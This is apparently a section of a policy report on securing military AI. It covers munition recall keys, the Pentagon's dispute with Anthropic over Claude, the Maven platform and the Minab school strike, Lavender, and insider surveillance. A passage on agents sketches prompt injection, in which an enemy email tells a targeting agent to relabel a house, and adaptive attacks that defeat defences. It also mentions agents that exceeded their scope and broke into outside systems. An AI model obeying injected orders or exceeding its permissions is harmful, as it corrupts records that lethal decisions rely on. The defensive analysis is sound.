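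Requiring two people to approve each stop order would make the power to stop harder to steal, but it would also delay a genuine stop. Letting one person stop the munitions and requiring two to restart them would be better. An intruder with one key could still halt an attack, so a force that cannot tolerate interruptions may prefer the opposite rule.

### What a captured weapon gives away

Iran obtained an American RQ-170, a stealthy and unarmed surveillance drone, in December 2011. The public evidence about the capture falls well short of proving that spoofing can steal an advanced military aircraft, though people often cite the case as proof.

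| Question | What is known | What Iran has claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Did Iran have the drone? | Yes. It showed the aircraft on television, and President Obama asked for it back | The same |
| Why did it come down? | The cause is not public; American officials blamed a malfunction | An electronic warfare unit took control of it |
| How did it land? | It was largely intact, but banners hid its underside | An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that jamming and false GPS signals led it to land in Iran as if at its base |
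| What did Iran learn from it? | Iran displayed a lookalike in 2014, and Israel shot down a similar Iranian drone in 2018 | It decoded the drone's recordings and broadcast some of the video |

The engineer's account is possible in principle, but nobody has publicly shown that the RQ-170's receiver would accept false signals, perhaps civilian ones, after losing the military signal. Damage to the underside would not show whether the drone malfunctioned or was deceived, since either could lead to a hard landing. The lookalikes are good evidence that Iran copied the drone's shape, which anyone can measure, but not that it extracted the software or the keys.

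American officials reportedly considered sending a team to recover or destroy the drone, but decided that this risked a war. An uncrewed weapon needs automatic protection for its secret material because nobody is on board to destroy it. Even a crew may not destroy everything in time. When an American spy plane made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan in 2001, its crew of 24 did not manage to destroy all the secret material before Chinese soldiers boarded.

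The usual method is to keep the keys in memory that loses its contents without power, and to cut the power if somebody opens the case. Princeton researchers and their colleagues showed in 2008 that ordinary memory chips can hold data for seconds after losing power, and much longer if chilled, so a careful designer overwrites the keys as well. False alarms can also disable working munitions. If a hard launch triggers erasure in one munition out of 100, a force of 1,000 loses ten.

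Erasure sometimes fails, so a captured munition should contain nothing that can be used to control the others. Giving each munition a different key achieves this but makes a recall slow, because headquarters has to send each one a separately tagged order. With a digital signature, like the one on software updates, headquarters can send the same order to every munition, and each munition holds only a public key, which can check orders but not sign them. The table applies the slow link described above, with one transmitter sending 25 bits a second, to 1,000 munitions.

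| How the munitions check a stop order | Time to stop all 1,000 | What the key in one captured munition can forge |
|---|---|---|
| One shared secret key | 8 seconds | Orders to all 1,000 |
| A secret key for each group of 20 | About 7 minutes | Orders to 20 |
| A different secret key for each | 2 hours 13 minutes | Orders to itself |
| A digital signature of 64 bytes | 26 seconds | Nothing |

If each munition has its own secret key, a mass recall takes too long to be useful during a 40-minute flight. The 64-byte signature works best here, but future quantum computers may be able to forge it. A common replacement that should resist them uses 2,420 bytes, and sending the same order with it would take 13 minutes. A force might therefore sign its recalls and keep separate secret keys for orders that redirect one munition.

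The owner can replace a lost key within hours if the other munitions are within reach. Losing a model is worse, because retraining and testing a replacement may take weeks. Encryption protects the stored model in a munition that has lost power, but the munition must decrypt the model to use it in flight. The owner can reduce the loss by loading only the target descriptions the mission needs, perhaps three types of radar instead of 60.

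Erasing everything would also destroy the flight log, which investigators need after an accident. The munition can encrypt each log entry with a public key whose matching secret key never leaves the owner's country. An enemy who finds the wreck could not read the log, but the owner could if somebody returned it.

### What a supplier can control

The supplier of a weapon's software may be able to stop or modify the weapon without capturing or hacking anything. A company might be able to switch off a system that runs on its own servers, forbid certain uses by contract, or train its next model to refuse them.

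The White House set out to end such powers in NSPM-11. The memorandum's ban covers any ability to "prevent use of" an AI system, which seems broad enough to include a contract clause as well as a remote switch. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, to the extent the law permits. They may grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, observers largely see the termination rule as a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

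That dispute concerned Claude, a general-purpose language model, not software inside a munition. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a federal appeals court in April, describes a partnership with the Pentagon that began in 2024 and a 2025 agreement worth up to $200 million. In September 2025, the Pentagon asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic offered to relax its terms but kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

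On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's wording, and it refused. On 3 March, he formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, which allows the Pentagon to exclude it from its own systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon. On 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the appeals court's opinion at length.

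The Pentagon's argument starts with who should decide how a country fights. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, said that operational control belongs to the president and the department. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, adds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter critical technology can create a risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. On this view, if software refuses a task during an operation, the supplier's motives don't matter to the officer using it.

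Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote the memorandum behind the designation. He accused Anthropic of seeking an "operational veto" and cited the company's ability to change the model and its safeguards. He said an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad had also made him doubt that the software would keep working. Anthropic gave the court media reports linking this episode to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The company suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

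Michael gave a broader reason on CNBC in November, saying that Anthropic's terms prohibit battlefield management and weapons development, which is exactly what the Pentagon's suppliers do (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). This does not match Anthropic's account of its final offer, which kept only two prohibitions.

Anthropic argues that its model, Claude, is not safe enough for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. It says an error by Claude in an autonomous weapon could kill American troops or civilians, and that surveillance law does not account for what AI can learn from huge amounts of data about Americans. The company accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may choose another supplier, but objects to being treated as a saboteur for stating its terms openly.

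Anthropic also denies having the power the Pentagon fears. It says that once a partner has deployed Claude on a military system, the company cannot access the model, see how anyone uses it, change it or switch it off. It can influence the model only before deployment, and the government tests each version before using it. Anthropic adds that a company planning sabotage would have signed the Pentagon's terms and kept its place in the supply chain. It also points out that the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months and was still negotiating the day after the formal determination, when Michael wrote that the two sides were "very close".

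### What the courts decided

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in separate courts. On 27 August, a federal judge in California set aside the designation under the narrower law, which covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its public statements (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

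On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The 2018 law behind it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that manipulation does not require a bad motive and that training a model to refuse certain tasks qualifies. It also rejected the retaliation claim in this case, because the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not the company's views.

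By then, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The majority instead relied on the company's control over training and possible updates. It reasoned that the Pentagon needs new versions and cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber".

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", so it covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not mean the law to punish a contractor for honestly enforcing restrictions that the government dislikes. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and risking the label.

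National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that a company able to cut off a customer for non-payment could "deny" the government its software, and one that sends updates could "manipulate" it. The ruling could reach far beyond AI, because many ordinary software suppliers can do both.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026), a legal commentary, predicts that the full court will probably grant the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision appears to be public as of early December, so the designation remains in force.

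### Keeping the supplier out of a deployed system

The courts were deciding what the law allows and did not test the software. The government's retreat supports Anthropic on whether it can switch off a deployed model, although no independent test appears to be public. The Pentagon has a stronger case about future versions. A model trained to refuse a task can deny a commander that function as effectively as a broken part would, and testers will find the refusal only if they try the right tasks.

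Anthropic replies that a contract permitting all lawful uses would not remove any technical risk, because the supplier would still train the next model. This is a good point, but the contract still matters because a company that has promised to support a use has less reason to train the model against it, and the government has a remedy if it does. The contract would not protect against a thief or a foreign agent inside the company.

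The Pentagon can take away a supplier's control over the version of an AI model in use by running it on government computers, blocking outside connections and installing updates only after testing them itself. It can also keep a second company's model ready and practise switching to it. A contract that lets the government keep running its current version after a dispute would prevent an abrupt cut-off, but that version would become less useful as enemies changed their methods.

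To control later versions as well, the government would need the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the tools to retrain it and people who know how to use them. Many companies would refuse to provide these or would charge a great deal for them. The government would also have to guard the weights, because anyone who stole them could search for the model's weaknesses without capturing a weapon.

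## Securing surveillance and targeting platforms

An enemy would want to steal or corrupt the models inside a targeting platform, as well as the intercepts, locations and target records it stores. Many later attacks depend on this data.

A fusion platform may have thousands of users and run for years, whereas the radar-hunting munition has one operator and flies only once. The platform merges databases that different agencies built for different purposes, and it keeps records long after the people who wrote them have changed jobs. It harms people only when someone decides to act on its output. The officer who approves a strike may work in another building and know nothing about how the target record was created.

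### Maven and the agent network

The main American platform is Maven Smart System, made by the data-analysis company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 so that software could find objects in drone video that analysts had no time to watch. The system combines more than 150 data inputs for work ranging from targeting to command and control, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. In May 2025, the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of the programme, said the system had more than 20,000 active users.

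In March 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made Maven a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget. But CSIS points out each service is still building its own system on top of Maven or alongside it, so a correction to one target record may have to reach several systems.

In June 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it was building "an interoperable network of AI agents" for commanders while "keeping human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". An AI agent is a model that carries out a series of steps by itself, such as searching a database and then filing a report. The Pentagon does not appear to have published what these agents may read or change. In its April targeting doctrine, which NDTV quotes alongside Stanley's statement, the Pentagon expects to move from people initiating actions to "systems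 where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". An agent can also influence a person's decision, because it may choose which reports the person sees.

### Leaked feeds and sources

Militants in Iraq intercepted video from American drones using a program sold for capturing films and music from satellite broadcasts. In *Insurgents Hack U.S. Drones* (2009), Gorman, Dreazen and Cole of The Wall Street Journal reported that American troops had found recordings of the video on a captured militant's laptop in late 2008. Officials had known about the unencrypted video link since the Bosnian war of the 1990s but had assumed that local enemies would not know how to exploit it.

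An adversary who can see a drone's video learns which houses its operators suspect and when to leave them. The adversary can also put out a decoy and check whether it looks convincing from above. Encrypting the link prevents this, but every soldier and ally who needs the video must then have a compatible receiver and a key.

Stored records can do more damage than a live feed because they cover years and name people. In February 2022, a British defence official emailed a spreadsheet with the details of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had asked to move to Britain, many because they had worked with British forces. The Ministry of Defence discovered the leak 18 months later, when someone posted part of the spreadsheet on Facebook. It then secretly relocated thousands of people. Encryption would not have prevented the leak because the official was entitled to open the file.

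Limiting each account to the records its user needs reduces how much a stolen account exposes. If a platform has 20,000 accounts and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance that at least one is stolen that year is 86%. A single stolen account exposes every record if all accounts can open everything, but two stolen accounts expose at most 2% of the records if each can open only 1%.

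The platform can also separate what a source reported from who the source is. An officer choosing targets needs to know that a reliable person saw the building last week, but does not need the person's name.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles struck a girls' school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times. Amnesty International counts 156 dead, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed, as SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* notes.

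The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images showed a fence between the two and a separate school entrance by 2016, and painted walls and a football pitch by 2018. An American analyst recorded changes to the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the building as a Guard facility.

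In March, a preliminary military inquiry found that officers had taken the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to a New York Times report that Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) summarises. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays another finding that officials relied on satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. But the commercial images already showed the school and its pitch seven years before the strike, so either the military's images were older than reported or somebody misread them.

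In July, CNN reported that the targeting systems had displayed warnings about old records, but that senior commanders had approved some strikes anyway to save time. Two of its sources said this contributed directly to the attack on the school.

Hegseth had also cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, which left fewer people to catch the mistake. Nobody from the team reviewed the site. In earlier conflicts, staff spent hours preparing target lists, but Maven reduced much of that work to minutes.

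The table shows what was publicly known at the end of November.

| Question | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did American missiles hit the school? | Very likely, but Washington has not publicly accepted responsibility | Officials involved in the inquiry; a UN fact-finding mission |
| Did outdated data contribute? | Consistently reported, but not officially confirmed | Unnamed officials in several investigations; satellite images |
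| Did commanders override warnings? | Alleged | Three unnamed CNN sources |
| Did staff rely too much on Maven? | Alleged | Officials involved in the inquiry; Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault |
| Did AI choose the school? | Unknown | The site went through Maven and became a recommended target, but no account shows what part an algorithm played |
| Did an enemy tamper with the records? | No public account suggests it | – |

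The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* rightly stresses that the reporting behind the fifth row does not establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack a school. The reporting also does not show that AI was harmless. According to the officials, some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale information, and it is unclear why. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. If both accounts are correct, the staff were relying on a check that did not exist.

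The UN mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It found that the United States had acted recklessly and had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The outdated label could also have played a part, since a tip about a commander would seem more credible at an address listed as a Guard facility. The mission also concluded that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, so better guidance would not have helped. The White House rejected the report, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

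The Pentagon had not released its own report on the Iran school strike by 26 November, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Officials said in September that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months. In October the Pentagon said it was still under way, while Hegseth's advisers told staff they planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Both chambers' draft defence bills contain provisions to force the report's release.

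### Dates, sources and expiry

The building at Minab had changed, but nobody had updated its record. A digital signature could not have exposed this mistake, because it would have correctly confirmed that nobody had altered the record since it was written.

Every record therefore needs the date someone last observed the target, stored separately from the date someone last edited the file. Otherwise, copying an observation from 2013 into a new database could make it look like one from 2026. The record also needs its original source, because ten reports that repeat one database entry look like strong confirmation but are only one piece of evidence.

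The probability that a target has changed since the last observation depends on its age:

*chance of change = 1 − (1 − yearly rate of change)^(years since last observation)*

As a hypothetical example, if 1% of military buildings pass into civilian use each year, planners using 1,000 ten-year-old records would have about 96 that wrongly list a civilian building as military. If the records were one year old, about ten would be wrong.

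The same reasoning can set an expiry date. The next table gives the age at which the chance of change reaches 1%, again with invented rates.

| Target | Assumed rate of change | Record expires after |
|---|---|---|
| Barracks | 1% change use each year | 1 year |
| Command post in a rented building | Half move within six months | Under 3 days |
| Mobile radar | Half move within six hours | About 5 minutes |

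Target records should be checked in an order that reflects the harm a stale record could do as well as its chance of being wrong. Analysts preparing for the war reportedly updated records of mobile and higher-threat targets before those of fixed sites (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). This order makes sense if the aim is to hit as many military targets as possible, since records of mobile targets go out of date first. But a missile sent to a radar's old position will often hit an empty field, whereas one sent to a building with a new use will hit whoever has moved in.

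Expiry also has to block the record from the strike list until someone rechecks the target. According to CNN, the Pentagon's systems already gave warnings, and commanders dismissed them. An officer could still override the block in an emergency, but would have to give a signed reason. Rechecking 1,000 targets for 15 minutes each would take 250 hours, or one ten-hour day for 25 analysts, which seems manageable for a planned opening attack. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel in the Pentagon's legal office, similarly told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from responding to an attack.

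The law requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, as Human Rights Watch notes. A platform that displays the age of each record makes it harder to claim that nobody could have known the information was out of date.

Strict access rules can prevent corrections. An analyst in one compartment may have evidence that a target record is wrong, while the officer who uses the record is not cleared to see that evidence. The platform can solve this by marking the record "disputed, do not strike before review" without sharing the evidence. The mark reveals very little about the source, so the platform can send it to every system that holds a copy of the record.

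Software can help find such doubts. After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some. Targeting experts have also suggested automatic checks against public sites such as Google Maps. These checks would be useful, but an enemy can edit some public maps to label a headquarters as a school. When a check finds a mismatch, a person should therefore review the evidence, and the software should not remove the target automatically.

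### The claims about Lavender

The best-known allegation of error in AI targeting concerns Lavender, an Israeli system. Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), published by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system scored almost everyone in Gaza on the likelihood of being a militant and, at its peak, marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. They also said that staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 10% were wrong, and that the army then let officers treat the results almost as orders. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

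The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently.

The dispute is partly about words, because software that cross-references sources and scores people could fit both descriptions, but whether officers really examined each target is a question of fact. No outsider appears to have had access to the system or its records, so the 10% and 20-second figures remain allegations, although several insiders gave broadly consistent accounts.

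Even if the sample result is accurate, it is only a rough guide. Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700 people, but if staff checked 300 names, the true error rate could be from about 7% to 14% at the 95% confidence level, or roughly 2,600 to 5,200 people. The rate also applies only to the score threshold the army used when it took the sample. Abraham's sources said that the threshold changed, and that a looser definition of a militant brought in police officers and civil defence workers.

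They also described wrong matches involving people who had the same name as a militant or used a phone that had once belonged to one. The phone matches are another example of stale records, since a militant may use a number in March and his cousin may have it by October. The link between a person and a phone therefore needs its own expiry date, probably much earlier than a building's.

### Text that an agent obeys

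AI agents give attackers another way to corrupt records, one that doesn't require a password. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single stream of text, and nothing in the model strictly separates the two. If the material contains a sentence phrased as an order, the model may carry it out. This is called prompt injection.

On the fusion platform, an agent might read captured emails and update the list of targets. An enemy who expects this can write an email that tells the agent to treat a rival's house as a confirmed command post, then let the platform intercept it. The intercept is genuine, and the attack requires no break-in. A human analyst would probably find the instruction suspicious, but may see only the agent's summary.

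Commercial software has had this problem. In 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an outsider extract a company's data by sending an email the recipient did not have to open. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

Developers can train a model to ignore such orders or use a second program to filter them out, but neither method reliably stops a determined attacker. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences against prompt injection and related tricks, and defeated most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

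A more promising approach is to design systems that keep untrusted text separate from instructions. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) use two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan, while the other reads the untrusted text but cannot use tools. Ordinary software then carries out the plan, tracks the source of each piece of information, and blocks actions that the rules forbid. With these protections, the system completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an unprotected system.

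This separation prevents a captured email from adding a step to the plan, but the email can still contain false information. If the plan is to extract the address of a command post and the email gives the address of a school, the second model will extract the school's address. Extracted information therefore needs the same dates, sources and independent confirmation as other records.

It is safest to assume that an enemy will sometimes control an AI agent completely, so the agent's permissions should depend on how much harm the enemy could do with them.

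| Action | Should an agent be able to do it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise intercepts | Yes, with a link to the original | An analyst can check the summary |
| Propose a change to a target record | Yes, in a separate queue | Nothing changes until a person accepts it |
| Mark a record as disputed | Yes, up to a daily limit | A false mark delays a strike; thousands could stop a campaign |
| Change a target's location or observation date | No | A false entry would look like a new observation |
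| Lift an expiry block | No | The block would protect nothing |
| Send records outside the platform | No | One hidden order could leak a source's name |

Software outside the agent has to enforce these limits, because the agent may not follow an instruction in its prompt. The limits matter even when no enemy is involved, since AI companies disclosed several incidents in 2026 in which agents exceeded their assigned scope and broke into outside computer systems.

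### Misuse by people with access

Unlawful surveillance is also a security failure, even if every password and encryption key works as intended, because someone is using the platform for a purpose other than the one its owner authorised.

In 2013, the inspector general of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, told Senator Charles Grassley of 12 confirmed cases of deliberate misuse since 2003. Several involved employees who spied on partners or former partners. One man searched for six of a former girlfriend's email addresses on his first day with access in 2005, and an audit caught him four days later. Another listened to foreign women's phone calls over about five years and was discovered only because one of the women, who also worked for the US government, became suspicious. The count includes only detected misuse, which may partly explain why it is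 so low for an agency of that size.

AI makes this kind of misuse easier. Listening to five years of somebody's calls takes months, but an AI agent could summarise them in minutes. A merged platform could also add the person's movements, photographs and contacts, so the user would not have to request them from another agency, which might ask why.

The White House's NSPM-11 banned the use of AI for unlawful surveillance and ordered new governance policies for AI in national security systems within 90 days, according to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026). But older rules determine which surveillance is unlawful.

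The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act generally requires a court order to wiretap someone inside the United States for foreign intelligence, and officials who deliberately break this rule commit a crime. Executive Order 12333 and the Pentagon manual that implements it restrict how military intelligence staff collect, keep and share information about Americans. Staff may search for this information only as part of an authorised mission, and in many cases must delete it after five years unless it meets the rules for permanent storage.

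These rules mainly protect Americans and people in the United States, but most people recorded in a targeting platform are foreigners abroad. The rules also have fewer provisions on data that agencies buy. In 2021, the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought phone location data from commercial brokers and did not believe it needed a warrant to use the data. It had searched the American part of that data five times in two and a half years.

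Several bodies check compliance: each agency's auditors and inspector general, the Pentagon's intelligence oversight office, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, and the intelligence committees in Congress. They are better at catching violations by a lone analyst than violations ordered from the top, because the president can dismiss many of the overseers. In January 2025, Trump removed the Pentagon's inspector general and three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which left the board without a quorum.

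All these bodies need to know who searched for what. A tamper-evident log gives each entry a fingerprint that also depends on the entry before it:

*fingerprint of entry n = F(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)*

If an administrator deletes a search from the log, every later fingerprint stops matching. The administrator could recalculate them all, so the platform has to regularly send the latest fingerprint to someone outside the administrator's control, such as an inspector general or a court. Comparing the log with that fingerprint then reveals that something is missing, although it cannot restore the deleted entry.

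Auditors also need a way to find the few improper searches in a long log. If 20,000 users each make 50 searches a day, the log gains a million entries daily. Auditors who read 1,000 random entries a day have only about a 1% chance of catching someone who made ten improper searches. Requiring a case number for every search and flagging unusual searches works better. Unusual searches include those for an American number or for somebody who shares the analyst's address. An agent acting for an analyst needs its own name in the log, or the analyst can blame the agent and nobody can tell which of them ran the search.

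### Should the whole chain count as a weapon?

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes unarmed platforms, so strengthening its rules would not help secure them unless its scope also changed. Writing for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose to close this gap by treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system. They argue that software that assigns a target to a drone and orders the attack selects and engages targets as much as a munition does. They would therefore extend the definition to any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it runs in a munition or in the software that commands one.

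The argument is sound for software that can order an attack by itself. If the software picks a target and sends a drone that only carries out the order, reviewing the drone alone would miss the software that made the decision. The change would also extend the directive's requirements for testing and resistance to deception to this software.

However, the proposed definition would not have covered Minab. According to the military, people approved the targets, so Maven did not engage anything without further human intervention. Bondar and Mande also describe a much broader scope that covers any agent in the military whose actions can lead to death or destruction. That would include Maven, but arguably also a translation program or an agent that orders fuel for bombers. A rule this broad would either overwhelm the senior officials who review weapons or lead to so many exemptions that it had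 little effect.

Regular updates are also a problem, because a platform with more than 150 data inputs changes constantly, while a munition's design may stay the same for years. If every new input counted as a substantial change, the senior panel would have to review Maven almost continuously. CSIS urges the United States to experiment with autonomy sooner to keep up with Russia, and says the military should own the software that directs its drones, so restraint does not appear to be the main purpose of its new definition.

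A narrower rule would work better. Software that can start an attack without a person's approval should go through the same senior reviews as an autonomous weapon. Software that only nominates targets should have to meet the directive's standards for testing and resistance to deception and follow binding rules on record dates, expiry and logs, but not every update should need a senior review. The Pentagon could apply the second set of requirements to Maven now, without first deciding whether it is a weapon.

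## Human approval as a safeguard

American rules are less strict for software that only nominates targets, because a person decides on each attack. An enemy can deceive or overload this human safeguard, just as it can a machine.

### Approval, veto and permission in advance

People can control an attack at different points. If they approve each attack, the system doesn't attack until somebody agrees to a particular target. If they supervise with a veto, the system attacks unless somebody stops it in time. They can also approve a mission in advance by setting limits, such as the radar-hunting munition's search box and 40-minute limit, and leave the choice of target to the weapon.

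Academic writers often call approval of each attack "human in the loop" and the veto "human on the loop". Just Security matches these roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous and operator-supervised classes. If the person is distracted and does nothing, an attack that needs approval is delayed, but one that is only subject to a veto goes ahead.

### Two phrases for human control

The American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States told the UN in 2016 that it had deliberately left the phrase vague because the right level depends on the weapon and its surroundings. The standard does not prohibit any class of weapon, but it does exclude designs that give commanders no way to exercise judgment, such as a munition whose search area they cannot set. Britain's JSP 936 uses a similar phrase, "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove,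 an Australian Army website.

Campaigners prefer "meaningful human control". A News reports that Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. Austria, Brazil and Chile used the phrase in their 2018 treaty proposal. Austria and Brazil were also among the seven countries that asked for treaty negotiations before the November 2026 conference, according to Khaama Press.

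The table applies the American policy and the campaign's position to four cases. Some entries are inferences, since neither side has ruled on these examples.

| System | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Meaningful human control" |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun in automatic mode | Allowed | Probably allowed, with restrictions |
| Radar-hunting munition | Allowed if it passes the senior reviews | Depends on whether the box and time limit are tight enough |
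| Munition that hunts people | Allowed if it passes the senior reviews | Banned |
| Platform whose nominations people approve in seconds | Outside the directive | Approval may be too hasty to count as control |

Much of the disagreement is about whether a commander must know which object the weapon will hit, or only what kind of object and where. Neither phrase specifies how much time an approver needs or what evidence they should see, so two governments could adopt the same wording and run very different checks.

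### What a reviewer can catch

Suppose the fusion platform produces 1,000 nominations, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer who rejects half of the wrong ones and none of the right ones approves 950, including 50 errors. The error rate falls from 10% to 5.3%.

An attacker may also corrupt the evidence on the reviewer's screen, so that the map, the summary and the target's history all support the false nomination. The reviewer then has no reason to object. If the attacker does this for every wrong nomination, the rejection rate can fall towards zero and up to 100 errors can get through, each still logged as approved by a person.

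In general, the result depends on two rejection rates:

*share of approvals that are wrong = W(1 − c) / [W(1 − c) + R(1 − f)]*

Here *W* and *R* are the numbers of wrong and right nominations, *c* is the share of wrong ones that the reviewer rejects, and *f* is the share of right ones that the reviewer rejects. The check lowers the error rate only if *c* is greater than *f*. A reviewer who rejects half of all nominations at random leaves 50 errors among 500 approvals, so the error rate is still 10%, and also rejects 450 genuine targets.

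Human reviewers are best at catching errors that are visible and depend on context, such as when a supposed barracks has a football pitch beside it, but they do badly when all the evidence has the same flaw. According to Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle*, people checked the strike on the school in Minab using satellite images and intelligence reviews, and still let it proceed.

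In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former American Ranger, describes a similar failure on a much smaller scale. He was leading a platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009, 20 hours into a firefight. Intercepted radio calls indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

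Ramos thinks software that flags contradictions might have helped, but he wants a person to keep the final decision in close ground combat. He argues that a machine can classify a child crouching by a road but cannot judge whether the child is playing, hurt or planting a bomb. He may be right, but his own mistake is better evidence of the need for independent sources than of the value of human judgment. His snipers and gunners may have read the movement as hostile partly because they already expected an attack.

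### Ninety seconds each

If two reviewers split 80 nominations an hour, each reviews 40, which leaves 90 seconds per nomination with no breaks. Without hacking any system, an enemy can cut that to 45 seconds by deploying enough decoys to generate another 80 plausible nominations an hour.

If a proper check takes three minutes, the two reviewers can finish only 40 of the 80 nominations. The form of control determines what happens to the other 40. The table assumes that eight of the 80 are wrong, that these eight are spread evenly, and that reviewers catch half of the wrong ones they examine.

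| Reviewers' screens | Approval of each attack | Veto | Approval in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 38 attacks, 2 wrong | 78 attacks, 6 wrong | 80 attacks, 8 wrong |
| Showing forged evidence | 40 attacks, 4 wrong | 80 attacks, 8 wrong | 80 attacks, 8 wrong |
| Switched off by an enemy | None | 80 attacks, 8 wrong | 80 attacks, 8 wrong |

When the screens work, replacing the approval rule with a veto rule doubles the number of attacks and triples the number of wrong ones. An enemy who can switch off the screens stops the campaign under the approval rule, which may be what he wants, but under the veto rule the attacks continue without their only check.

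### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's output despite good reasons to trust it.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from an aircraft's shape whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The researchers attributed the advice to either an AI or a human analyst, and described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

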